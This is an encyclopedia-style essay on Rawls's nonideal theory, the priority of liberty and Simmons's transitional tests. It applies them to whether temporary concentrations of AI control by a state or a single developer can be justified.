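# Transitional nonideal theory and temporary concentrations of AI control: must emergency measures restore equal liberty?

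## What is nonideal theory?

Nonideal theory is the part of a theory of justice that deals with people who do not comply with just rules, and with conditions too poor for a just society to work. The name comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002). In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971), Rawls divided the subject into ideal theory, which describes a just society, and nonideal theory, which covers punishment, just war, civil disobedience, revolution, compensation for past wrongs, and the weighing of one unjust institution against another. He called these the "pressing and urgent matters" but spent most of the book on ideal theory, because he thought they could not be understood systematically without it.

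Temporary power is a subject for nonideal theory. A government that suspends elections during a war gives its citizens less than justice requires and promises to make up the difference later. So does a body that takes sole charge of a dangerous technology until others can safely share it. To judge such an arrangement, we first need to know the ideal it departs from.

### The two principles and the basic liberties

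Rawls reached his account of the just society through a thought experiment in which people set the ground rules of their society without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life. He argued that they would choose two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to a set of basic liberties compatible with the same set for everyone else. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

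In the book, the first principle promises "the most extensive total system" of liberties. Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a lecture replying to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, changed this to "a fully adequate scheme". The lecture also made plain that the principle protects particular liberties and gives no special standing to liberty in general. The list, put together from the book and the lecture, runs as follows:

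- freedom of thought and liberty of conscience;
- the political liberties, chiefly the right to vote and to hold public office, together with freedom of speech and assembly;
- freedom of association;
- the liberty and integrity of the person, including freedom from physical assault and psychological oppression;
- the right to hold personal property;
- the protections of the rule of law, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest and seizure.

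Rawls deliberately kept the list of basic liberties short because each addition risks weakening the protection of the most essential ones. The list excludes the right to own means of production and the laissez-faire conception of freedom of contract.

Rawls put the two principles in what he called lexical order. Just as a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only when the first letters match, we compare the wealth of two societies only when both satisfy the principle of equal liberty. Suppose a country must choose between two constitutions. Under the first, every adult votes and each household earns 40,000 a year. Under the second, a tenth of the adults lose the vote, the growth policies they used to block are adopted, and every household, including theirs, earns 60,000. Lexical order selects the first constitution, and would do so even if the second offered 600,000. Rawls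 himself used the case of voters who block growth, and held that the answer stays the same even when those who lose the vote would become richer.

Under Rawls's lexical order, no gain in income can make up for losing the vote. Economists, by contrast, usually assume that a large enough gain in one good can make up for a small loss of another. Rawls pointed out that in general no continuous utility function can represent a lexical order. His priority of liberty is the rule that a society may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of basic liberties. He conceded that this ranking looks extreme, but defended it as an approximation that holds under certain conditions.

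### Two assumptions, and what happens without them

Ideal theory assumes compliance, meaning that people generally act justly and do their part in upholding just institutions, and it assumes favorable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* illustrates the second assumption: citizens must not be so hungry that they can no longer reason about right and wrong, and nations must not be struggling with famine or the collapse of their states. A theorist who gives up either assumption is doing nonideal theory.

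Rawls split nonideal theory into two parts. One part concerns adjustments to natural limits and historical accidents, which need not involve any wrongdoing. For example, children have less liberty than adults, and even a well-ordered society regulates the exercise of conscience to keep public order. The other part concerns the just response to injustice, as when an intolerant sect would suppress its rivals if it could, or when hostile sects arm themselves for civil strife. Rawls thought these were very different problems, partly because he believed people's inclination to injustice depends on how just their institutions are, rather than being a fixed feature of social life. The rules that allow for childhood can be permanent because there will always be children. The same reasoning does not justify a permanent measure against an armed sect, since better institutions may remove the sect's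 reasons for arming.

It is less clear how far the two principles still bind once the assumptions fail. The people in the thought experiment chose them with favorable conditions in mind, and Rawls allowed that under other conditions "it is possible that they no longer hold". He still used their order as a guide to which injustices to remove first. But he admitted that the guide would fail in the more extreme cases, which might have no satisfactory answer. He offered examples and an "intuitive idea", and said he would not attempt a systematic treatment.

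Later philosophers have used the words "ideal" and "nonideal" in several different debates. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, distinguishes three. The first is about compliance, such as how much a rich person should give to the poor when other rich people give nothing. The second is about realism, or how far principles of justice should take into account hard facts about selfishness and conflict. The third contrasts "end-state" theory, which describes the society to aim at, with "transitional" theory, which is about how to improve the existing society. Temporary power raises all three debates to some degree, but its justification depends on the third.

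On a given day, a six-month emergency government and a lifelong dictatorship may hold the same powers over the same people. A theorist with only a picture of the just society would have to judge them equally far from it, even though they differ in what they lead to. In *The Law of Peoples*, a later book that Valentini quotes, Rawls described nonideal theory as the study of how a society might reach its long-term goal, "usually in gradual steps". A. John Simmons, in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), developed this idea into a path requirement, on which an unjust arrangement must be a morally permissible and effective step toward a just one. For restrictions on liberty, Rawls added a restoration condition: the restriction must be part of a course of change that eventually makes it unnecessary.

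### Reasonably favorable conditions

In the 1981 lecture, Rawls required the priority of liberty only under "reasonably favorable conditions", meaning social circumstances that allow a society to establish the basic liberties effectively, and its members to exercise them fully, if the political will exists. He thought these conditions depend on a society's culture and traditions, how well its people have learned to make institutions work, its level of economic development, and no doubt other things as well. A modest level of wealth would be enough, in his view.

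The clause about political will prevents rulers from exempting themselves from the priority of liberty simply by refusing to follow it. Suppose a government could hold fair elections next month but refuses to. The will is missing, but conditions are as favorable as they were before the refusal, so the priority of liberty still applies and the government is violating it.

Rawls went on to say that "in our country today", meaning the United States in 1981, reasonably favorable conditions do obtain. He thought this evident enough to need no argument. Whether Americans had the political will was, he said, "a different question entirely". On this view, anyone who would set aside equal liberty in such a country for the sake of prosperity or public safety must first argue that the favorable conditions have lapsed. They can lapse, because institutional skill decays when nobody practises it, so a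 judgment about 1981 may not hold for later years.

Pointing to a grave danger does not meet that burden. Rawls argued this for political speech, which he thought a government could suppress only if free institutions could no longer work or take the steps needed to preserve themselves. Neither a war nor a foreseeable threat to the state's survival is enough to meet this condition. His example was the American Civil War, during which the country held free elections in 1862–64. He concluded that there had never been grounds for suppressing political speech in American history, and that a country with vigorous democratic traditions need never face such a breakdown unless it was "simply overwhelmed from the outside". Rawls based this strong claim only on his reading of one country's history, and he acknowledged that he had no systematic account of the line between an emergency and a breakdown.

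### Concentrated AI control

None of these works discusses artificial intelligence, so any application to it is an inference from the theory. Concentrated AI control here means that one body, or a few, decide how to build and use the most capable AI systems, and others cannot check them. A company that leads its market therefore lacks this kind of control as long as a court, a regulator or a rival can still stop it.

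Two cases show how such control might come about. In the first, a state monopolizes frontier development, meaning work on the most capable systems of the day. It forbids private laboratories to train these systems, moves the work into a single national program, and lets a small group of officials decide who may use the results, without oversight by courts or the legislature. In the second, the law stays the same, but one developer's systems become so advanced that competitors cannot match them and public authorities can neither inspect them properly nor resist their use.

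The state monopoly seems to violate liberty more clearly, though its ban on private training may not be the reason. If AI systems and the machines that run them are means of production, the right to own them is not a basic liberty, and a state could remove it without violating the first principle. But a ban broad enough to stop people from studying or discussing AI would restrict freedom of thought. The more serious problem is that when a few officials control such powerful technology and neither voters nor judges can correct them, the political liberties and the rule of law become much weaker.

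In the case of the single developer, citizens keep all their formal rights. But Rawls also required that the political liberties have "fair value", so that people of similar gifts and motivation have roughly equal chances of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their economic and social class. A developer with unmatched systems for persuasion, research and planning could end that equality.

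The two principles arguably apply to the company, though a defender of the company might object that Rawls wrote them for the "basic structure", a society's major political, economic and social institutions, and warned that they may not suit private associations. He singled out the basic structure because its effects on people's lives are "so profound and present from the start". A firm that nobody could check, and that controlled a technology everyone else depended on, would have effects of the same order. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because Rawls granted that the concept of the basic structure is somewhat vague at its edges.

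Someone who wanted to justify either arrangement could draw on both parts of nonideal theory. They could appeal to the limits of human knowledge and skill, and argue that the technology may be too dangerous at present for many people to control. Or they could appeal to injustice, and argue that the control is a response to a rival who may be about to use the technology to dominate everyone else. They could even argue that AI might overwhelm a democracy from the outside, which is the one situation that Rawls left open. If one of these arguments is sound, it is sound only while the danger or the rival lasts, and during that time those in control have the means to make their position permanent. When, if ever, may anyone hold such control temporarily?

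## When does Rawls allow liberty to be restricted, and on what condition?

In a few pages of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls works out what the priority of liberty allows in poor conditions and adds the restoration condition. He revised these pages in early 1975 for a German translation, partly to meet Hart's criticisms, but the revised English text did not appear until 1999. The changes made his theory stricter about temporary restrictions.

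### Lesser liberty and unequal liberty

Rawls's priority rule covers two cases. If a restriction reduces everyone's liberty equally, as a citywide curfew does, it must strengthen the total system of liberty that everyone shares. If it leaves some people with less liberty than others, as when the curfew covers only one district, the inequality must be acceptable to those who have less.

Rawls judges a restriction that applies equally to everyone by asking whether it increases a representative citizen's freedom on balance. A bill of rights, for example, stops the majority from legislating on certain subjects. Every voter loses some power, so the restriction is justified only if it makes every voter's other liberties safer. He thinks citizens should accept limits on majority rule up to the point where the danger from losing a little more control over their rulers equals the added security.

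His harder example is a weapons statute. Members of rival religious sects are collecting guns and forming armed bands, and civil strife is close. The government bans the possession of firearms and lets the courts convict anyone who has one in her house or on her land, unless she can prove that somebody else put it there. She can be convicted even if she knew nothing about the gun or took reasonable care. Rawls grants that this breaks the rule-of-law precept that the law must not demand what people cannot do. An innocent woman could go to prison because she cannot prove that a stranger hid a rifle in her barn. He still thinks citizens might affirm the statute as the lesser of two evils, because armed bands threaten the average citizen's freedom more than the risk of a wrongful conviction does. But the penalties must not be too severe, since prison is a drastic loss of liberty.

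The statute applies to both sects and to everyone else, so one representative citizen can stand for all of them. If the police searched only one sect's houses, liberty would be unequal, and the government would have to justify the searches to that sect and could no longer do so by citing the average citizen's safety.

Rawls thinks unequal restrictions are harder to defend than equal ones. Anyone defending an unequal restriction must show that the people with less liberty would accept it in return for better protection of their other liberties. His example is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give better-educated citizens extra votes. Mill thought everyone would gain, including those with only one vote. Rawls says this argument satisfies the priority of liberty only if the extra votes make the other liberties of the less educated more secure.

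Rawls compares Mill's voters to passengers on a ship, who let the captain steer because he knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. If better-educated people likewise knew more and shared everyone else's aims, plural voting, which gives them extra votes, "may be perfectly just". Mill also wanted to limit the extra votes so that educated people could block laws that served only the uneducated but could not pass laws that served only themselves. Rawls uses the proposal to show what form its defense must take, without endorsing it. Anyone who claims sole charge of a dangerous technology because they understand it best is making the same argument, and they would need both to know more than the people affected and to share their aims.

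In the 1981 lecture, Rawls distinguished restricting a liberty from regulating it, and admitted that he had failed to do so at crucial points in the book. A debate needs rules about who speaks when, because not everyone can speak at once. Such rules regulate free speech, whereas a ban on arguing for a certain religious or political doctrine restricts it. Regulations can be permanent without violating the priority of liberty, so they need no plan for their removal. Restrictions are harder to justify, even in wartime. For example, Rawls held that being the least socially disadvantageous way to raise an army could not justify a draft law that discriminates between groups of citizens.

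### The restoration condition

Some societies cannot yet make all the basic liberties effective. Rawls lets such a society forgo part of certain freedoms when it must do so to become one in which everyone can fully enjoy all the basic liberties. His restoration condition is that we must make sure the present course of change will eventually produce social conditions "under which restrictions on these freedoms are no longer justified". In an earlier chapter, he says that a society may restrict these liberties only as far as is necessary to prepare for that time.

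Necessity and restoration are separate demands. A newly independent country with no voter register might postpone its first election for two years to compile one. If it could not hold a fair election without the register, the delay is necessary. If the government also closes the newspapers for those two years, it needs a separate argument, because that does not help anyone register. And if it never hires registrars, the delay fails the restoration condition, because the country is not moving toward an election.

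Rawls states the condition in a passage about unequal liberty, but his earlier remarks on necessity also cover lesser liberty. So the weapons statute should presumably lapse once the sects disarm, though he mentions no end to it. He mentions no end to plural voting either. If some people were always wiser than others, those with one vote might accept the arrangement indefinitely. Someone who holds power temporarily must therefore show both that the people with less liberty could accept the arrangement and that it is leading to its own end.

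The 1971 text was more permissive. Rawls then thought that the strict priority of liberty applies only once a society reaches a certain level of development. Below that level, a more general conception of justice applies, which allows any social good, including liberty, to be distributed unequally if everyone benefits. He wrote that it may be reasonable to forgo some political freedoms when "the long-run benefits are great enough" to transform a poor society into one where people can fully enjoy equal liberty. He also allowed that, under bad conditions, some liberties might be worth little enough that people could be compensated for losing them.

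In the revised text, Rawls dropped the passage about large benefits and required that the loss of liberty be necessary for the transformation. He also added that a society should realize the more central liberties first if it can. In 1971 he had said that we could fall back on the general conception when necessary, but he replaced that sentence with one that allows people to exchange basic liberties for economic gains only in "extenuating circumstances".

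The difference would matter to a government that suspended elections for fifteen years to industrialize, then resumed them after incomes had tripled. Under the 1971 wording, the government could cite the higher incomes as part of its defense. Under the revised wording, it would have to show that political liberty could not have worked at the old level of income, and that the country could not have reached the new level while holding elections. Very few governments could show both, though many could point to higher incomes.

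Rawls also changed his argument for the priority of liberty. In 1971 he argued that as a society grows richer, further wealth matters less to its members and liberty matters more, until it becomes irrational to trade liberty for wealth. He later replaced the paragraphs that made this argument, explaining that they contained a serious mistake. In the new version, he says that free people give the highest priority to their ability to form and revise their own aims. Material needs can excuse a restriction because people must meet some of those needs before they can exercise their liberties. On this view, poverty is relevant only as an obstacle to liberty, so a government cannot excuse a restriction by citing growth beyond what is needed to remove that obstacle.

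Another change, which may be accidental, is that in 1971 the defender had to *show* that things would eventually improve, while in the revised text we must *make sure* that they will. A person can show this once, at the start, but making sure of it takes continued attention and a willingness to change course if the expected improvement does not come.

### Which liberties can wait

Rawls thinks historical conditions can justify restricting some liberties but not others. He says a lesser political liberty may have been justified in many historical situations. He mentions Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British statesman, who thought that Parliament could represent people who had no vote. Rawls calls this account unrealistic but allows that it may have had "an element of validity" in its time. He also thinks the case for fair equality of opportunity is less compelling under such conditions.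 But historical limits did not justify slavery, serfdom or religious intolerance, even in Burke's century, and they never justify the loss of liberty of conscience or of the rights that protect the integrity of the person.

Rawls explains this ranking in his discussion of voting. Classical liberals thought the political liberties matter less in themselves than liberty of conscience and personal freedom, and are valuable mainly because they make governments respect people's other rights. If they had to choose, they would prefer a good sovereign who upheld the rule of law to a democracy that did not. Rawls says the priority of liberty permits this view but does not require it. He himself also valued political liberty for its own sake, because taking part in politics as an equal strengthens people's sense of their own worth and teaches them to consider interests other than their own.

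The ranking creates a problem for temporary power because, if the main role of the vote is to protect other liberties, people who give it up also give up their means of defending the rest. Rawls himself wrote that political power "rapidly accumulates and becomes unequal", and that those who gain the advantage can often use the state and its laws to keep it. So a ruler who respects conscience and bodily integrity while withholding the vote may be following Rawls's order exactly, yet his subjects may have no way to make him grant the vote.

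Rawls's best reply is that a society may forgo only part of its political liberty. Which part it keeps would then depend on the purpose of the restriction. A country that cannot yet run a national election can still have independent courts, a press that reports on the government, and elected town councils. If the political liberties protect the other liberties, a transitional government should keep the most protective ones for as long as it can. Rawls does not develop this argument, but it fits his instruction to realize the more central liberties first.

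### The prisoners of war

Rawls lists slavery among the things that historical limits never excuse, yet a page later he describes a case in which it might be defensible. City-states that have always killed captured soldiers agree by treaty to keep them as slaves instead. Rawls thinks this form of slavery may be less unjust than the custom it replaces.

Rawls can consistently hold that poverty and backwardness cannot excuse slavery, but that slavery may be tolerable if it relieves an even worse injustice. Under the treaty, the captive loses his personal liberty instead of being killed, as he would have been under the old custom. This argument does not rest on the captors' gains, which Rawls says would not justify slavery even if they exceeded the captive's loss.

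Several features make the arrangement defensible. The free citizens of more or less equal cities accept it, and all of them run the risk of capture. The slavery is not hereditary, and the captors do not treat the slaves too severely. Rawls also expects the practice to disappear, because each city would rather have its own people back than keep foreign slaves. In time, the cities will presumably start to exchange prisoners. Changing one feature at a time lets us see how much each contributes.

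Rawls's reason for expecting slavery to end depends on each city wanting its own people back as much as the other does, so it fails when the risk is no longer shared. Suppose that two equal cities each capture 50 soldiers a year. Both want a one-for-one exchange, because it brings everyone home. Now suppose that one city is much stronger and captures 90 soldiers while losing 10. The same exchange brings home 10 on each side and leaves 80 of the weaker city's soldiers in slavery. To free them, the stronger city would have to release all 80 and get nothing in return, and it has no reason of its own to do so. The treaty may still improve on the old custom of killing captives, since being a slave may be better than being dead.

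*The slavery becomes hereditary.* The defense then fails completely, and Rawls rejects such slavery outright. The treaty improved the captive's position because his captors would otherwise have killed him, but nobody was going to kill his daughter. The city can free her without returning to the old custom, so her slavery does not save anyone from a worse injustice. This is true even if she would never have been born had her father died on the battlefield.

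If the cities already exchanged prisoners, a treaty to enslave them would be a step backward, even if the citizens agreed to it freely and shared the risk equally. Judging a reform against the custom it replaces is easy to abuse, because a ruler may be able to choose the starting point. A city could begin killing captives this year so that it could offer slavery as a reform next year. Rawls does not discuss this possibility. It seems reasonable to leave out of the comparison any injustice that the reformer introduced or could simply stop, just as a government cannot escape the priority of liberty by refusing to hold elections.

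*The slaves become valuable.* Suppose a city discovers silver and puts its captives to work in the mines. The mine owners grow rich and gain more influence over the city's policy than the families of its missing soldiers have. Most citizens would still be better off exchanging prisoners, but the owners can block it. The first treaty still saved lives, but slavery can no longer be defended as a stage on the way to something better, because the city is no longer moving toward anything better. This variation probably matters most for temporary power in general, since the arrangement itself gives some people a reason to oppose ending it.

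The original example has a weakness too. At the start of the book, Rawls says that we may tolerate an injustice only when it is necessary to avoid a greater one. But exchanging prisoners would also have stopped the killing, and would have been better for everybody, so it is unclear why slavery was necessary. The most plausible explanation is that the cities did not yet trust each other enough to exchange prisoners, and slavery was the best arrangement they could agree on. In that case, slavery is defensible only while the distrust lasts, and a negotiator who could have secured an exchange but settled for slavery would have no defense.

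Rawls writes that this slavery will "presumably" end because each city has an interest in getting its soldiers back, but he does not have anyone work to end it. That interest may be enough when it is strong and the cities are equal. But it does not ensure that the slavery ends, and Rawls requires such assurance when a society forgoes political liberties.

### Consent after the fact

People who take power temporarily often say that everyone will thank them later. Rawls addresses this argument in his discussion of paternalism, which means overriding someone's wishes for their own good. He allows it for children, the seriously injured and people whose mental condition prevents them from looking after themselves. Whoever decides for such a person must be able to argue that the person will accept the decision after developing or recovering the ability to reason.

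Later acceptance is necessary but not sufficient to justify paternalism. Rawls imagines two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. A psychological process could convert each to the other's view against their wishes, and both would later sincerely accept their new beliefs. He says that we may not do this. A paternalist must also show that the person's reason or will has evidently failed or is absent. And the treatment must follow the principles of justice and what we know of the person's more permanent aims, or failing that, the things that people need whatever their aims are. Without these conditions, paternalism could permit attacks on people's convictions and character "by any means" likely to produce consent later.

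The example works because the two people are converted in opposite directions. If later approval could justify the process, it would justify making the first person a believer and the second an unbeliever, and it would equally have justified leaving them as they were. The process produces approval whatever the belief is, so the approval is no evidence that the belief is better or that the conversion was right.

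The same reasoning applies to a government that restricts liberty and controls what people hear while the restriction lasts. Suppose it censors its critics and rewrites the schoolbooks for ten years, then holds a referendum in which 90 percent of voters approve of what it did. The result shows mainly that the censorship worked. Rawls says that methods of education must respect the same limits as paternalism. The vote would be much better evidence if people had been free to hear the case against the government throughout. But adults of sound mind do not meet the conditions for paternalism, so a government cannot justify treating them paternalistically by expecting them to agree later.

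### How long, who decides and whose consent

Rawls sets no time limit on "eventually", so a ruler could admit that the restrictions must end and still put the end off for a century. The strongest reading relies on his demand for necessity. If a society may restrict liberty only as far as is necessary to prepare for the restriction's end, it must lift the restriction as soon as the preparation is complete, whatever date it first announced. The change must also be under way already, because Rawls refers to the society's present course. Suppose that a government says it will hold elections when 80 percent of adults can read, and that literacy stands at 60 percent. If literacy rises by two points a year, elections are ten years away. If it is still at 60 percent after five years, the government can no longer claim to be moving toward elections. The government would also have to explain why voting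 should require literacy.

The rule on unequal liberty also requires that the people with less liberty be able to accept the arrangement for the sake of their own other liberties. Someone who will die before the restrictions end gains nothing from their ending, so it is hard to see how she could accept the arrangement unless it protects her other liberties during her lifetime. This requirement does not set a deadline for ending the restrictions, but it rules out sacrificing one generation's liberty entirely for the benefit of the next.

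Rawls also does not give anyone the authority to decide whether a restriction is still necessary. He says we should reason about the question from the position of those with less liberty, as a member of a constitutional convention or a legislature would see it. If the ruler decides, the condition may have no practical effect.

Rawls's account of the rule of law gives the best support for an independent judge. It requires that judges be independent and impartial, that trials be fair and open, and that "no man may judge his own case". Rawls wrote this about courts, but the reason for it applies at least as strongly to a ruler who decides whether his own powers should continue. These protections are also basic liberties, so a ruler who abolishes independent review adds a further restriction, which he must justify separately from the first. He might reply that only he has the information needed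 to judge the danger. That would be a good reason to hear his evidence, perhaps in private, but he can give evidence without also deciding the case.

The word "acceptable" is also unclear. It could mean that the people with less liberty actually agree, or that they would agree if they thought about it properly. Rawls's examples include both kinds of agreement. The citizens of the city-states actually accept their treaty, but the voters in Mill's scheme *would* accept having fewer votes, and the representative citizen who accepts the weapons statute is imaginary.

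Actual agreement is too weak a test on its own. Rawls describes caste and feudal societies in which people resign themselves to the rank they believe nature or providence has assigned them. He does not think their acceptance makes the ranks just, because a just society may not keep order by spreading false or unfounded beliefs. Hypothetical agreement is also too weak a test if the ruler decides what people would agree to, because he can always imagine a sensible subject who agrees with him.

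A stricter test combines the two by asking whether people who know the general facts about their society, and who judge from the position of those with less liberty, would accept the inequality for the sake of their own other liberties. Rawls gives reasons to expect that they would usually refuse. Accepting less than equal liberty would weaken their political position and publicly mark them as inferior. The actual opinions of people with less liberty are evidence for this test, though Rawls does not make this point. They may agree because they are mistaken or afraid, but when they object, they are describing the loss of liberty from a position the ruler has never occupied, and he needs a strong reason to think they are wrong. A ruler who forbids them to discuss the arrangement can no longer find out whether it is acceptable to them.

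## What makes an unjust step permissible on Simmons's account?

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, Simmons gathered Rawls's scattered remarks on transition. He thought philosophers had adopted Rawls's terms without examining them, and he pointed out that the two largest recent books about Rawls mentioned the distinction between ideal and nonideal theory only in passing. From Rawls's remarks he drew four tests for political choices in an unjust society.

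### Rawls's formula

Three of the tests come from a sentence in Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Nonideal theory, Rawls wrote, looks for policies that are "morally permissible and politically possible as well as likely to be effective". He was writing about foreign policy, and specifically about how peoples with just or at least decent institutions should treat aggressive "outlaw states", which reject any fair law between nations, and "burdened societies", whose history or poverty makes good government very difficult. Simmons uses the same formula for justice within a single society.

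Rawls thought the formula needs an aim, because nonideal theory has no objective until we have identified the ideal "at least in outline". Existing conditions affect how to reach the ideal, but they don't determine what it is. For example, reformers in two countries may both aim at equal political liberty, but only those with honest courts can start by suing election officials.

The fourth test gives priority to the most grievous injustices. It comes from *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls measured the urgency of an injustice by how far it deviates from perfect justice.

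### The four tests

In a hypothetical country, landowners sit in an upper chamber that can veto any law. Most rural people work on the landowners' estates and cannot vote. A reforming government controls the lower chamber and wants everyone to have equal political liberty.

A policy must first be morally permissible. Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, takes this to mean that it must not infringe anyone's legitimate moral interests "too profoundly". A government plan to end the veto by shooting the landowners would fail this test even if it worked. Rawls put similar limits on just wars. A people that fights in self-defense must still distinguish the enemy's leaders from its soldiers, and both from its civilians.

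The policy must also be politically possible, meaning there must be some hope of putting it into practice. A bill to abolish the upper chamber has almost no chance of passing if the upper chamber has to approve it. The goal may still be right, but the government needs another way to reach it.

People who share an ideal can disagree about what is possible because they disagree about what keeps an injustice in place. Hendrix contrasts the view that injustice survives mainly through unexamined custom, which he associates with Mill, with the view that it survives because the economy depends on it, which he takes from Marx. A follower of Mill might publicize that the landowners praise equality before the law while denying their workers the vote. A follower of Marx would expect little from this as long as the estates need cheap labor, and would wait for new factories to draw the workers away.

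The third test is that the policy must be likely to move society in the right direction. Rawls gave an example of a policy that is permissible and easy to carry out but may fail this test. Well-ordered peoples can expose the cruelties of an outlaw state in a public forum, and over time this may put some pressure on its rulers. But he thought such pressure is unlikely to work by itself, and that other states may have to back it up by refusing economic help.

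Finally, the government should deal with graver injustices before lesser ones. If it has time for only one bill this year, and Rawls's ordering of the principles is right, it should extend the vote rather than widen access to the universities.

The tests call for different kinds of knowledge. Simmons assigns permissibility and grievousness to moral and political philosophy, and adds that judgments of grievousness depend on a prior theory of the ideal. Political possibility and likely effectiveness are questions for political scientists, economists and psychologists. All of these experts also need detailed knowledge of the particular society, which Hendrix suggests they will often have to get from people there. Rawls gave philosophy an even smaller role. He thought that bringing all societies to accept a just law of peoples was a matter of political wisdom and partly of luck, and that philosophy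 had little to add.

This division of labor means that no single expert can justify a temporary power. An economist might show that rule by decree would speed up land reform without showing that it is permissible. A philosopher who has shown that five years of such rule would be tolerable if it led to equal liberty still cannot say whether it would.

### Transitional and integrated

Simmons describes Rawls's nonideal theory as "strongly transitional" and as having an "integrated" goal. A comparative theory ranks two arrangements by how just they are, while a transitional theory also takes into account where each leads. The goal is integrated because it is to end the society's injustices as a whole, so a policy that removes one is not a success if it makes the rest permanent.

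Suppose the landowners offer to accept free schools for the workers' children in exchange for command of the rural police. The school bill alone is an obvious improvement, but landowners who command the police can keep workers away from the polls even if the workers have a legal right to vote. Simmons would have us judge the bill and the transfer of police command together, as one part of a plan for the whole society.

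Simmons concludes that it can be right to choose a policy that is morally worse in the short term if the better-looking policy would permanently block progress toward full justice. This seems to conflict with the fourth test, which puts graver injustices first, when the only quick way to end the worst injustice is a bargain that entrenches all the others. The most natural answer is that the test orders the steps within a strategy and does not permit a step that would defeat the strategy. The test still matters because a government with several routes to full justice should take the one that ends the worst injustices soonest.

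### Lower and higher peaks

Simmons illustrated the point in a reply to the economist Amartya Sen, who had argued that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the tallest. Simmons answered that which of two lesser peaks is higher matters "conclusively only if they are both on equally feasible paths" to the highest one. A climber may have to go down into a valley to reach a higher mountain, because walking only uphill would take her to the top of the nearest hill.

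Simmons does not think we need a complete account of the ideal before we start. He compares the ideal to the highest mountain peak. For a while we can head in the general direction of the Himalayas and decide between Everest and K2 when we get to India, but we have to know roughly where the serious candidates are. He writes that taking up nonideal theory with no ideal at all is "simply to dive blind".

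Carroll (2016), in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, draws Simmons's landscape as a graph, with possible societies in a row and height showing how just each one is. If the graph has a single peak, a society that keeps making improvements will reach the top. If it has several, the society may get trapped at a lower one.

Carroll cites a calculation by the social scientist Scott Page. Three different heights can be arranged in a row in six ways. Four of these have a single peak, and the other two have the lowest height in the middle. For 14 heights, there are more than 87 billion arrangements, and only 8,192 have a single peak. The calculation counts every arrangement equally, but real societies are not arranged at random. Countries with similar institutions are probably similarly just, which makes the landscape smoother. The calculation therefore shows that we cannot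 assume a single peak, but it is little help in estimating how many peaks there are.

### Two reforms

Suppose the country with the landowners' veto scores 50 on a scale of justice from 0 to 100, and the best it could ever realistically reach is 95.

Reform A is a pact with the landowners. They agree to fair wages, schools and votes for everyone in elections to the lower chamber. In return, the constitution makes their veto permanent and forbids anyone to amend it. The country rises to 70 and stays there.

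Under reform B, the government dissolves the upper chamber and rules by decree for five years while it breaks up the estates and registers every adult to vote. Even the people who had representatives lose them, so the country falls to 45. If the reform succeeds, the country then elects a legislature on equal terms and reaches 95, but if it fails, the country remains at 45.

A comparative theorist who looks only at the next step chooses A, because 70 is better than 50 and 45 is worse. One who looks further ahead might compare 70 with 95 and choose B, but she would then be judging the reforms by where they lead, as Simmons recommends.

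Someone who wants to maximize expected justice needs to know how likely B is to succeed. If the chance is 60 percent, B's expected final score is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 45, or 75, which is higher than A's 70. If the chance is 40 percent, B's expected score is 65, so A is better. The two are equal at 50 percent.

That calculation ignores the years in between. If the maximizer instead adds up the scores for each of the next 40 years, Reform A yields 70 × 40, or 2,800. Reform B yields 45 in each of the five years of rule by decree and, with a 60 percent chance of success, an expected 75 in each of the other 35, which makes 2,850. B is still slightly better. But if rule by decree lasts ten years, B's total falls to 2,700, so by this standard whether B is the right choice depends on whether the government leaves on time.

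Simmons judges a reform as part of a strategy for reaching full justice, not by adding up scores. Reform A fails because it closes the only route there. Reform B can pass if it is permissible, possible and likely to be effective, and a 60 percent chance presumably counts as likely.

The case is harder if B has only a 40 percent chance of working. B is then no longer likely to succeed, and A still has no chance of leading to a just society. Hendrix describes Simmons as favoring the policy with the most promise of reaching a just society, and on that description the government should choose B, since any chance is better than none. It should choose B even if the chance were 5 percent, which is very hard to accept because B's expected final score would then be 47.5, below where the country started. If we take the word "likely" seriously, the government should reject both reforms and look for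 a third. This is more plausible, though the farm workers would go without wages, schools and votes during the search.

### Why permissibility comes first

The example has not yet covered the first test. Suppose the government can carry out reform B in two ways. In the milder version, the courts stay open, newspapers keep publishing and nobody goes to prison without a trial. In the harsher version, the government locks up 3,000 of the landowners' relatives without trial to keep the landowners quiet. The detentions raise the chance of success from 60 to 95 percent. Because they are unjust, they also lower the country's score from 45 to 40 until the government succeeds, or permanently if it fails.

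The maximizer counts the imprisonment as a loss but still chooses the harsher version, because its expected final score is 92.25, against 75 for the milder version. On Simmons's account, if locking up innocent people is impermissible, the government must rule out the harsher version before comparing the options, even if the chance of success has risen to 99 percent.

The order matters because a large enough gain can outweigh any harm that we enter into a sum. If imprisoning the relatives counts as minus 5, a gain of 6 outweighs it, and if it counts as minus 50, a gain of 51 does. A filter excludes any step that fails it, however large the gain, and in this respect it resembles Rawls's lexical order. It also corrects for a gap in the scores, since a country's total does not show whether everyone loses a little or 3,000 people lose everything.

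### What could "permissible" mean?

Simmons's account is weakest on moral permissibility. As Hendrix notes, neither Simmons nor Rawls defines the term with much precision, although it determines which options the other tests apply to. A definition has to separate the injustices that people may have to bear for a time from those that nobody may impose. "Permissible" cannot mean "just", because then every unjust step, including reform B, would fail before anyone considered where it leads. If it meant "justified by its results", it would only repeat the test of effectiveness.

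Rights could determine which unjust steps are permissible. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls lists a special class of urgent human rights, including freedom from slavery and serfdom, some liberty of conscience, and the security of ethnic groups from mass murder. He adds that Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights may also belong, depending on how they are interpreted. If they do, the list would rule out the harsher version of B, because one of those articles forbids arbitrary detention.

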